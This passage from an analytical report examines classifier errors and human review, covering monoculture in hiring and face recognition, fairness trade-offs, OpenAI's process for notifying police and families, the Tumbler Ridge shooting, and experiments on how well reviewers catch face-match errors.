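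This tolerance warrants caution. Varying the number of real criminals in the scenario from none to four made no detectable difference, which suggests that respondents were not weighing the harm against what the screening achieved. The scenario also left out repetition. Someone may accept a 13% risk on each trip and still object to a system that stops the same few people every time. The researchers themselves wonder how well people can take account of privacy harms to others.

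### When many organisations use the same system

A person whom one bank wrongly refuses can usually try another. This remedy fails if the second bank uses the same classifier, a concern that *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) discusses for employers and lenders. Researchers speak of algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and of outcome homogenization when particular people get a bad result from all of them. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure:

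homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

A value of 1 means that the failures coincide no more often than they would by chance. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for one example. Three commercial programs for recognising emotions had error rates of 15.6%, 31.6% and 32.3% on one set of face images. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 1.6% of the images. They all failed on 6.6%, so the measure is about 4.

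Toups and colleagues found an excess of this kind on all eleven datasets they examined, which covered text, speech and images. Some cases may be hard for any program, but the researchers easily labelled their sample of the failures by hand. Improving a program did little for these cases. When one program improved, cases that both its rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it corrected. An industry can therefore report better accuracy every year while its programs keep misclassifying largely the same people.

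The causes are less clear. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers for related tasks either on the same records or on different samples from the same source. Classifiers trained on the same records generally failed on the same people more often, even though average error rates hardly changed. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups would miss much of it. Building several classifiers on one large pretrained model gave mixed results. With images, classifiers trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than those built on a shared model, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

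*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real decisions, using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position scores how they played. If the score is below 0.5, the model does not recommend the applicant, and a recruiter is unlikely to look further. On average, 42% of applications fall below this threshold. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would fail at all four, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% still failed at all ten. A more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate, also predicted fewer of these repeated failures than were observed. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so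 poor results from one session can count against her for most of a year.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected if each company decided independently. The two datasets cover different kinds of jobs and define success differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the shared vendor. Rejection by every employer also does not prove a mistake, because the study did not measure who would have done the work well.

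*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion at all. The hiring study gives this view some support. When the researchers had 495 pymetrics models score 939 sampled applicants, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and with a more realistic choice of positions, applicants would have to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

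### Differences by sex, age and origin

Pooling data across positions can also hide disparities between groups. Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators may investigate when this ratio falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 in 10.6% of positions, which had received about a quarter of all Black candidates' applications.

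In face recognition, misses and false matches have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, misses depend heavily on the photograph. Poor exposure of dark or fair skin and a camera at the wrong height for a tall person both make them more likely. False matches occur even in excellent pictures, mainly because faces are anatomically alike. A group may have more of them if the developer trained the program on too few of its faces. Better lighting would therefore help people the system misses much more than people it wrongly matches.

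In its 2024 tests, NIST found that the accuracy of age estimation also depended on image quality, sex, region of birth and age, and on how these combined. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that both average errors and group differences had shrunk among the newest programs by May 2026. In NIST's age checks, a false negative is a person who is old enough but is judged too young. One of the newest programs, from Onfido, had a false negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males, so it wrongly rejected about twice as large a share of eligible males. These were still the lowest and second-lowest rates NIST had recorded.

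The most detailed recent figures are for the program that British police use to search custody photographs. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers compared photographs of 401 volunteers with about 180,000 police images. The first column of figures below gives the share of searches that returned a match when the person was not on file. The second gives the share that missed a person who was on file, at a stricter threshold that produced no false matches.

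| | Wrongly matched, threshold 0.8 | Missed, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The stricter threshold removes the false matches, but the system still misses people in some groups more often than in others, and the group with the highest error rate changes from Black women to Black men. In this kind of search, a false match wrongly identifies somebody already in the police database, whom an investigator may then treat as a possible suspect. A miss may leave a suspect unidentified, which harms the victim more than the person missed.

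The laboratory's figures also suggest that errors recur for the same individuals. It ran about ten searches per volunteer for people not on file. If the searches had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% false-match rate for the 60 Black women would be about 1.2 percentage points. The reported standard error is 2.6 points, which suggests that the 9.9% is an average over women with very different risks, some whose photographs repeatedly produced false matches and others whose photographs produced none.

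Who is falsely matched also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates but were only 1% of those arrests, while white men would make up 29% and were 69% of the arrests.

Database size also matters. According to *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), small differences in the chance of a false match per pair of faces grow in a large search. The real police database holds about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as the test. If the chance of a false match per pair is one in a billion for one group and ten in a billion for another, and the comparisons are independent, a search of 19 million images would wrongly match about 2% of the first group and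 17% of the second.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had complained of losing leads because the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month, so the number with a potential match would have fallen from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month. Judging the reversal would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct, which these figures don't show.

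The Home Office relies on people to limit the effects of the bias. A trained operator and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and police must seek other evidence before acting. That safeguard may work, but the laboratory tested only the program, not the operators. Outside scrutiny was also limited. The deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before.

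A better program can reduce the problem considerably. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the intended replacement made no errors on the same images over a middle range of thresholds. At a much stricter threshold, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, whereas the older program had missed more of the men. The test used fairly clear photographs and the smaller database, so the error-free range could narrow or vanish with poor camera footage and a database of 19 million images.

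Small numbers of false alerts make it harder to judge whether live face recognition treats groups equally. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man) set off false alerts at a threshold of 55 against a list of 180,000 faces. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and called the program equitable at this setting for smaller, more realistic lists. But three alerts are too few to show that the groups have equal error rates, and the difference became statistically significant when the threshold dropped to 50.

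### Why the measures of fairness conflict

If two groups have different base rates, even a well-built classifier that makes some errors cannot have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate for both. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved versions of this result in 2016.

Take two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 belong to the category the classifier is looking for, and in group B, 200 do. An operator can equalise any two of the three measures:

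| Equal in both groups | Group | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | A | 400 | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 80% |
| | B | 160 | 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 50% |
| Precision and miss rate | A | 400 | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 80% |
| | B | 160 | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) | 80% |
| Precision and false positive rate | A | 100 | 400 (80%) | 25 (5%) | 80% |
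| | B | 160 | 40 (20%) | 40 (5%) | 80% |

The pattern follows from the odds formula for precision, (b / (1 − b)) × (d / f). The first factor, the base rate odds, is 1 in group A and 1/4 in group B. If the detection rates are the same, equal precision requires a false positive rate four times as high in group A as in group B. Precision and false positive rates can then both be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the classifier wrongly flags nobody.

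Both groups can have a fair complaint. If precision and miss rates are the same for both groups, an innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. If error rates are the same, half the flags in group B are wrong, and a reviewer who trusts every flag equally will trust group B's flags too much. The false positive rate seems more important when a flag leads straight to a penalty, because it measures an innocent person's risk of being flagged. Precision matters more when a reviewer uses the flag as evidence. The base rates may themselves be doubtful, because records such as arrests partly reflect where the police looked.

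### What review does to the gaps

Suppose a reviewer checks every flag from the case where the classifier has equal error rates for both groups. In each group, the reviewer accepts 20% of the wrong flags and rejects 33% of the correct ones. Group A is left with 268 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 93%. Group B is left with about 107 correct flags and 32 wrong ones, a precision of 77%. The gap in precision shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16, but the miss rate in both groups rises from 20% to 46%.

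With the reject option, also called selective classification, the reviewer sees only the cases the classifier is unsure about. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that this can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves, so an operator who looks only at the average will think the system is working well.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 cases from each of two groups. It gets 100 wrong in the first group and 300 in the second, whose slang was missing from its training data and often leads it to give wrong labels with high confidence. A reviewer then takes the 250 cases in each group where the classifier's confidence is lowest. These include 80 of the first group's errors but only 50 of the second's. In the remaining 750 cases per group, which the classifier decides alone, accuracy rises from 90% to 97% for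 the first group and falls from 70% to 67% for the second.

If the reviewer gets 80% of the referred cases right, she makes 50 mistakes in each group. Total errors fall from 100 to 70 in the first group and stay at 300 in the second. A perfect reviewer would leave 20 errors in the first group and 250 in the second. Both groups would have fewer errors, but the second would have more than twelve times as many as the first, compared with three times before the review.

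The 2020 study found that deferral could still work well when the classifier was equally accurate for all groups before it declined any cases, which is a reason to fix the classifier before adding reviewers. Madras and colleagues reported that another approach, learning to defer, could make a system both more accurate and less biased.

The value of human review depends on whether reviewers make different mistakes from the program. Toups and colleagues compared dermatologists with programs that classify skin images and found that the dermatologists shared errors with one another even more than the programs did. A second doctor may therefore repeat the first one's mistake. But the programs agreed with one another more on darker skin, in both their errors and their correct answers, while agreement among the dermatologists was similar across skin tones.

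## Human confirmation before a report to police or family

OpenAI has its staff confirm a flag before the company warns the police, a parent or a friend that a user may be about to harm someone. A mistaken report to the police is much harder to undo than a mistake about a user's age. An adult whom a chat service mistakes for a teenager can usually correct the error with a selfie, but police may arrive at the home of someone who was only writing a crime story before anyone notices the mistake.

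### From a flag to the police

In the confirmation review that OpenAI described in April 2026, staff decide whether a user has broken the company's rules and, separately, whether the user may carry out an act of violence. If a violation warrants a ban, OpenAI tries to revoke access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and watch for new ones.

Most bans for violence involve only OpenAI and the user. In a limited number of cases, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk against structured criteria, with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarised an earlier version of this process, in which a reviewer could report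 anyone who posed an imminent threat to others.

Each additional stage of confirmation can only remove cases. In the earlier example, a service had 900 correct flags for planned violence and 99,999 wrong ones. Suppose a case must pass a reviewer, an investigator and a manager, who judge independently and each pass 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones. The police then receive 461 correct flags and 800 wrong ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 37%, but the company has set aside almost half of the real threats it detected. In practice the three would read the same file and often agree, so precision would rise less and fewer real threats would be set aside.

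OpenAI has also announced milder measures that take effect automatically. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary of a company post from 30 October, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. A novelist whose chat is ended by mistake can start another, so the lack of human review matters less here than it would before a call to the police.

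### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They cannot read the teenager's conversations, but if OpenAI's system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may alert them by email, text message or push notification. The alert contains only the information parents need to keep the teenager safe. Bot Mutiny reports that in July 2026 OpenAI also began telling parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence.

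OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, which the company began rolling out on 7 May 2026. A user nominates one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, the user receives a warning that OpenAI may notify the contact, along with suggestions for how to start a conversation with the contact. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with a link to advice on how to talk about it but no quotations from the chat.

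OpenAI promises that a person will review every such notice before it goes out, and aims to finish the review in under an hour. That target is a compromise, because a longer review would probably catch more mistakes but a suicidal person may not have that long. The company admits that a notice may not reflect exactly what someone is going through.

Human confirmation protects the contact from false alarms better than it protects the user. The automated system warns the user before a reviewer checks the flag, so even if the reviewer dismisses it, she already knows that the system flagged her as possibly suicidal. Some users will find the warning considerate, and others will stop confiding in the system.

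A mistaken notice to a trusted contact usually leads to an awkward call from a friend the user chose for that role. This does much less harm than an unexpected police visit, so it makes sense to send the notice on weaker evidence. Parents are a harder case because a teenager did not choose them, and they may be part of what distresses her.

Both features work only if somebody has set them up. The 15-year-old boy from the earlier example, who told the service he was 22, probably has no parent linked to his account. Even when a parent is linked, the alerts may not arrive. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of this failure in October 2026. The same month, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the teen version and found failures in five key areas.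 An alert can fail because the classifier never flagged the chat, a reviewer dismissed the flag, or the message wasn't delivered. More reviewers would help only with dismissed flags, and only if the first reviewers had been rushed.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in British Columbia. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), she had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought her messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

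On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* lists the victims as her mother and half-brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. She wounded about 25 others and then killed herself. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

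After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting banned users who return had missed. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) describes court documents indicating that she had used the same device. Victims and families who are suing OpenAI allege that she kept discussing attacks and weapons with ChatGPT for months.

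Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said afterwards that the company had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later he received a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirming that staff had reviewed the account in June 2025 both for violations and for a possible referral. She wrote that they had banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for telling the police.

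O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose an imminent danger without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account to the police. She promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

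In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and notes that the company's description of its safety process, published a few days later, did not mention the town. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026).

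### Why the flag led nowhere

The classifier flagged the right account eight months before the attack. Human reviewers read what it had found and correctly concluded that the user had broken the rules, but people then made the wrong decision about whether to report the user to the police.

Much of the blame belongs to the reporting rule, which required planning that was both credible and imminent. The attack was still eight months away. If the user had no definite plan in June, the staff may have applied the rule correctly and still failed to report someone who later killed, and better training in the same rule would not have helped.

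The rule was also ambiguous. O'Leary's letter refers to imminent "planning", while a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the test was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. A person who imagines shootings for days without mentioning a date or place may pose a serious risk but show little sign of planning. That would explain why colleagues disagreed about the same messages. The newer criteria resolve this ambiguity by allowing a referral without evidence of a specific plan, although the rule still includes the word "imminent".

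OpenAI told the Journal that its human reviewers can refer dangerous users to the police, but in this case the decision rested with the company's leaders. The employees who wanted to call the police apparently lacked the authority to do so, even though they had the information to judge the case. The government of British Columbia goes further in its own lawsuit, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this claim. If true, it would be more damaging to OpenAI than a split among a dozen colleagues, which somebody had to resolve.

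The ban made the shooter harder to assess. Reviewers are supposed to consider a user's behaviour over time, but her second account lacked the history that had alarmed staff. A company that bans someone without telling anyone can't use what it knows about that person unless it recognises them when they return.

OpenAI may have had another chance to reconsider the case before the attack. O'Leary wrote that it had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before her letter, so it may have loosened them by then. She doesn't mention rechecking the accounts that OpenAI had banned while the stricter ones applied. When an operator lowers a threshold, the cases just below the old one are the obvious ones to recheck first, and a case that a dozen employees had argued over should have been easy to find.

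### Judging the decision without hindsight

People who read about the June 2025 account now know what happened later, but at the time the employees saw a user who wrote about gun violence. An unknown number of other users write similar things and never hurt anyone, including novelists, frightened students, and angry people who calm down. Newspapers don't report the cases in which a banned user harms no one.

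A fair test of the old rule would take all the accounts that reviewers considered for referral in a given period, such as the first half of 2025, and find out what the users went on to do. If 5,000 people had written comparable messages and one of them attacked a school, reporting them all would have meant 4,999 unnecessary referrals. If there were only 20, the case for reporting them all would be much stronger. OpenAI could count the accounts, but it would need help from the police to find out most of the outcomes.

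Even without that count, the earlier formula for the threshold that minimizes expected loss can be used to estimate how likely an attack must be for a referral to be worthwhile. Suppose an unnecessary police visit counts as a loss of 1, an attack counts as a loss of 10,000, and a referral prevents a quarter of the attacks it concerns. Failing to refer a future attacker then counts as a loss of 2,500, so with these invented weights a referral is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1/2,501, or about 0.04%. If an attack counts as a loss of only 1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.4%. Both figures are far below what most people would call a credible and imminent threat, so on this reasoning the old rule was much too strict.

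The calculation is harder to defend when applied to a whole population. If 100,000 users each had a 0.04% chance of attacking, about 40 would attack without intervention. Referring them all would send the police to 100,000 people and prevent ten of those attacks. Officers could not give that many reports the attention they would give a few hundred. If overload reduced the share of attacks prevented from 25% to 2.5%, the break-even probability would be ten times as high. The formula also leaves out people who stop writing honestly because they know someone may report them.

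It is also uncertain whether a call in June 2025 would have saved anyone. The local police had visited the shooter's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that officers who knew this history might have recognised the danger if OpenAI had contacted them. That is plausible, because a worrying chat is stronger evidence of danger when it comes from someone who has recently had access to guns, and OpenAI's staff could not check the police file. But officers had intervened before, and the attack still happened. The province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" is fair if it means only that prevention was possible.

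OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without figures from an earlier quarter, outsiders cannot tell whether the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. The company also has not said how many referrals led the police to a real danger or, most relevant to Tumbler Ridge, how many accounts it banned for violence without a referral.

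*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The report will cover the second half of 2026, with an update every six months, and will include anonymised examples and what the company calls relevant data. If that data is only the number of referrals, the report will not show how well the process works.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for data from governments and 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, but not the number of users the company reported as violent. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 child safety reports for the same period, but also gives no number of police referrals for violence.

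### The dispute over a duty to report

Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI did not break Canadian law by staying silent, and would not have broken American law either. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from giving customers' data to the government. It permits but does not require a report when a service believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law works similarly.

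Whether the American statute covers chatbots is unsettled. Lee (2026) reports in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that OpenAI relied on it in asking a federal court to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, and the judge replied that OpenAI had not shown that the Act "applies to ChatGPT". Lee adds that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is reportedly seeking the logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report. The decision records would be especially useful for judging the review, because they could show what the employees believed at the time and who overruled whom.

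The lawsuits may create a duty where legislators have not. More than thirty complaints by people who were present at the shooting are now before one federal judge in San Francisco. British Columbia and the local school board filed their own suit there in September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that this suit relies on a duty to warn that no court has applied to an AI company. OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. In December it also asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive information and ideas. That argument seems to fit the claim that ChatGPT helped with the planning better than the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since a call to the police doesn't stop the user from receiving information.

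People who want a legal duty point out that the company had a warning and did not share it. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that American companies made such safety decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to examine them. Eby has called for a national threshold for reports to the police. A shared threshold would at least remove companies' temptation to set a high one to avoid the expense and embarrassment of referrals.

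One argument against a low bar is that police visits can harm the people who receive them. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's criticism of the company, says OpenAI also gave the Globe and Mail the example of a young person upset by officers who arrive unannounced. Such distress seems minor compared with eight deaths. Van Dort, who supports a duty, recognises a more serious danger: people may panic when the police arrive, and the encounter can escalate until someone is badly hurt. A wrongful referral can therefore, in rare cases, cause the kind of harm the policy is meant to prevent.

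Privacy is the other main objection. The Logic's *Regulating chatbots increasing privacy concerns* notes that chatbots hold much more intimate material than the social media posts covered by earlier Canadian proposals. A lower bar for referral also means more staff reading more conversations, because somebody has to confirm each flag. People with violent thoughts who want to talk about them are the most likely to change their behaviour. If they stop talking to the chatbot, the company loses the warning and they lose a conversation that might have calmed them. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so it is a reason for caution more than an argument against all reporting.

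A middle option is to require reports only in serious cases. Emily Laidlaw, research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could require AI companies to report threats, but she said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to inform the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety.

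Van Dort proposes a system for reporting threats of violence, modelled on American child protection law. Under that law, online services that learn of child sexual exploitation material must report it to a national tipline, which passes it on to the police. Large services that fail to report it face fines of up to $850,000. For threats of violence, companies would send what their algorithms flag to a similar tipline, and independent experts would decide whether to tell the police. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the decision would no longer rest with executives whose company might suffer from the publicity.

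The comparison with child protection is imperfect, though, because a file that matches a known image is strong evidence in itself, whereas someone has to interpret a chat about violence. Such matches produced 12,614, or 84%, of Anthropic's 15,079 child safety reports in the first half of 2026. Most flags for rare threats are wrong, so the tipline might receive a hundred or more innocent conversations for every dangerous one, and outsiders would read them all. A company reviewer could remove the obvious mistakes first, but then the company would again be deciding what the experts see. Van Dort concedes that a duty might not settle hard cases such as Tumbler Ridge, where a threat of imminent harm isn't necessarily clear.

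The effect of any duty also depends on what triggers the penalty. The child protection law applies once a service knows about the material, and does not require it to search. A similar rule for threats would give a company a reason to review fewer conversations, since it couldn't be fined for what its staff never read. A rule that punished every missed threat would encourage companies to report even doubtful cases. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts this effect in Canada, where unclear obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would encourage companies to monitor users and report to the police more.

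Bill C-34, which the Canadian government introduced on 10 June 2026, would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. It includes protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation*, 2026). Companies would have to report their criteria and processes for notifying the police (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). But the bill does not require companies to report violent content, an omission that British Columbia's attorney general criticised (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) still wants "clear, enforceable expectations" for identifying and reporting credible threats.

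The province asked for more than disclosure of the criteria, but disclosure would have been useful in 2025. A regulator who read that OpenAI required credible and imminent planning could have asked what the company did about users who had frightened its staff without naming a date. The bill would be stronger if it also made companies count the cases they considered referring but did not, because the harm from a strict criterion occurs in those cases.

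## How often reviewers catch the classifier's mistakes

A single case such as Tumbler Ridge can't show how often reviewers judge flags correctly, but experiments can, because the researchers know the right answer to every case they show. Many of these experiments use faces. A program labels two photographs as the same person, and a reviewer decides whether the label is correct.

### Untrained reviewers and wrong matches

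Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. The researchers ran four commercial programs on about nine million pairings of passport-style photographs and selected the pairs of different people that each program scored as most alike. They grouped these false matches by the strictest threshold each would pass. A program wrongly matches between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people at the lax setting, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million at the strict setting.

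Each volunteer judged 12 pairs without a time limit: three wrong matches from each of the lax, medium and strict settings, and three true matches. They answered on a scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same, and the researchers counted "not sure" as "different". The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the wrong matches at the lax setting, about 10% at the medium setting and 21% at the strict setting. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

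People with no training caught about four in five of the program's worst mistakes, which is better than critics of human review might expect. Detection fell from about 91% to 79% at the strict setting, so the share of mistakes accepted more than doubled. According to the paper's discussion, detection itself fell by more than half, but the paper's figures don't support this.

Psychologists measure how well a reviewer can tell right flags from wrong ones, however much evidence she wants before rejecting one, with a quantity called d′:

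d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of wrong matches accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. The 67% becomes 0.44 and the 8.5% becomes −1.37, so d′ at the lax setting is 1.81. At the strict setting, the 21% becomes −0.80 and d′ drops to 1.24. The volunteers had become worse at telling the pairs apart, not just more willing to say "same".

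A strict threshold removes the easy mistakes first, because two people who look only vaguely alike get a middling score that falls below it. The wrong matches that remain are between people who look almost identical, and human reviewers tend to confuse them too.

A stricter threshold is far safer overall, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the wrong matches. When comparing a million pairs of different people, a program set to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 1,000 wrong matches. At the volunteers' error rates, a reviewer would miss about 88 of them. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the program produces only ten wrong matches, and the reviewer would miss two or three. Anyone wrongly confirmed at the stricter setting will look very much like the person on file.

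How often reviewers catch mistakes also depends on the program. All four programs were about equally accurate on their own, but at the strict setting the volunteers accepted roughly 17% of the wrong matches from two of them and 29% from another. An organisation that compares programs only by their own accuracy will miss this difference. Edakoth and colleagues suggest testing how well people can catch a program's errors before buying it.

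The experiment's design could make reviewers look either worse or better than they are in practice. The researchers chose the hardest pairs at each setting, so reviewers should do better on average wrong matches. But the photographs were sharp and evenly lit, and camera footage would make the task harder. The collection was also too small to contain the close lookalikes found in a police database of millions. Nine of every twelve pairs were wrong matches, which may have encouraged people to answer "different". The 67% is the least reliable figure, because the four versions of the test contained only six different true matches between them, all chosen because the programs had scored them low. The volunteers also never saw the program's result, which a working reviewer almost always sees.

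### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a face recognition system sends 1,000 match alerts, each saying that someone's face resembles one on a watchlist, and 100 of them are wrong. Assume the reviewers perform as the volunteers did at the strict setting. The table also shows the results for two reviewers if their errors are independent.

| | Wrong alerts left | Right alerts kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
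| No review | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| One reviewer | 21 | 603 | 97% |
| Two reviewers, both must accept | 4 | 404 | 99% |
| Two reviewers, either may accept | 38 | 802 | 96% |

One reviewer rejects 79 wrong alerts and 297 right ones. Total errors rise from 100 to 318, so this reviewer is worth having only if a wrong alert is at least about four times as bad as a lost right one. Many people would accept that ratio for an arrest. Requiring a second reviewer to agree stops another 17 wrong alerts but loses another 199 right ones. Losing about 12 right alerts for each wrong one stopped is much harder to defend.

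The 4 in the table is probably unrealistic, because the same faces fool different reviewers. This matters because shops have tried using two checkers, and European law requires two people to confirm some identifications. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), three separate groups of participants judged the same 160 pairs of faces without help. For the 16 pairs that showed different people, the average ratings of any two groups correlated at 0.88 or higher, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two individual reviewers would agree less than that, because averages smooth out individual quirks, but some pairs evidently look like the same person to almost everybody.

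A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong alerts are near-doubles, which each reviewer accepts 80% of the time, and the other 80 are easy cases, which each accepts about 6% of the time. One reviewer still lets through 21. Two reviewers who must agree let through 13, nearly all of them near-doubles, instead of the 4 expected if their mistakes were independent. Reviewers also tend to reject the same true matches, so fewer of those are lost. If each reviewer accepts 90% of 600 easy true matches and 21% of 300 hard ones, two reviewers keep 499 right alerts instead of 404. A second reviewer therefore removes fewer wrong alerts, and fewer right ones, than the table shows.

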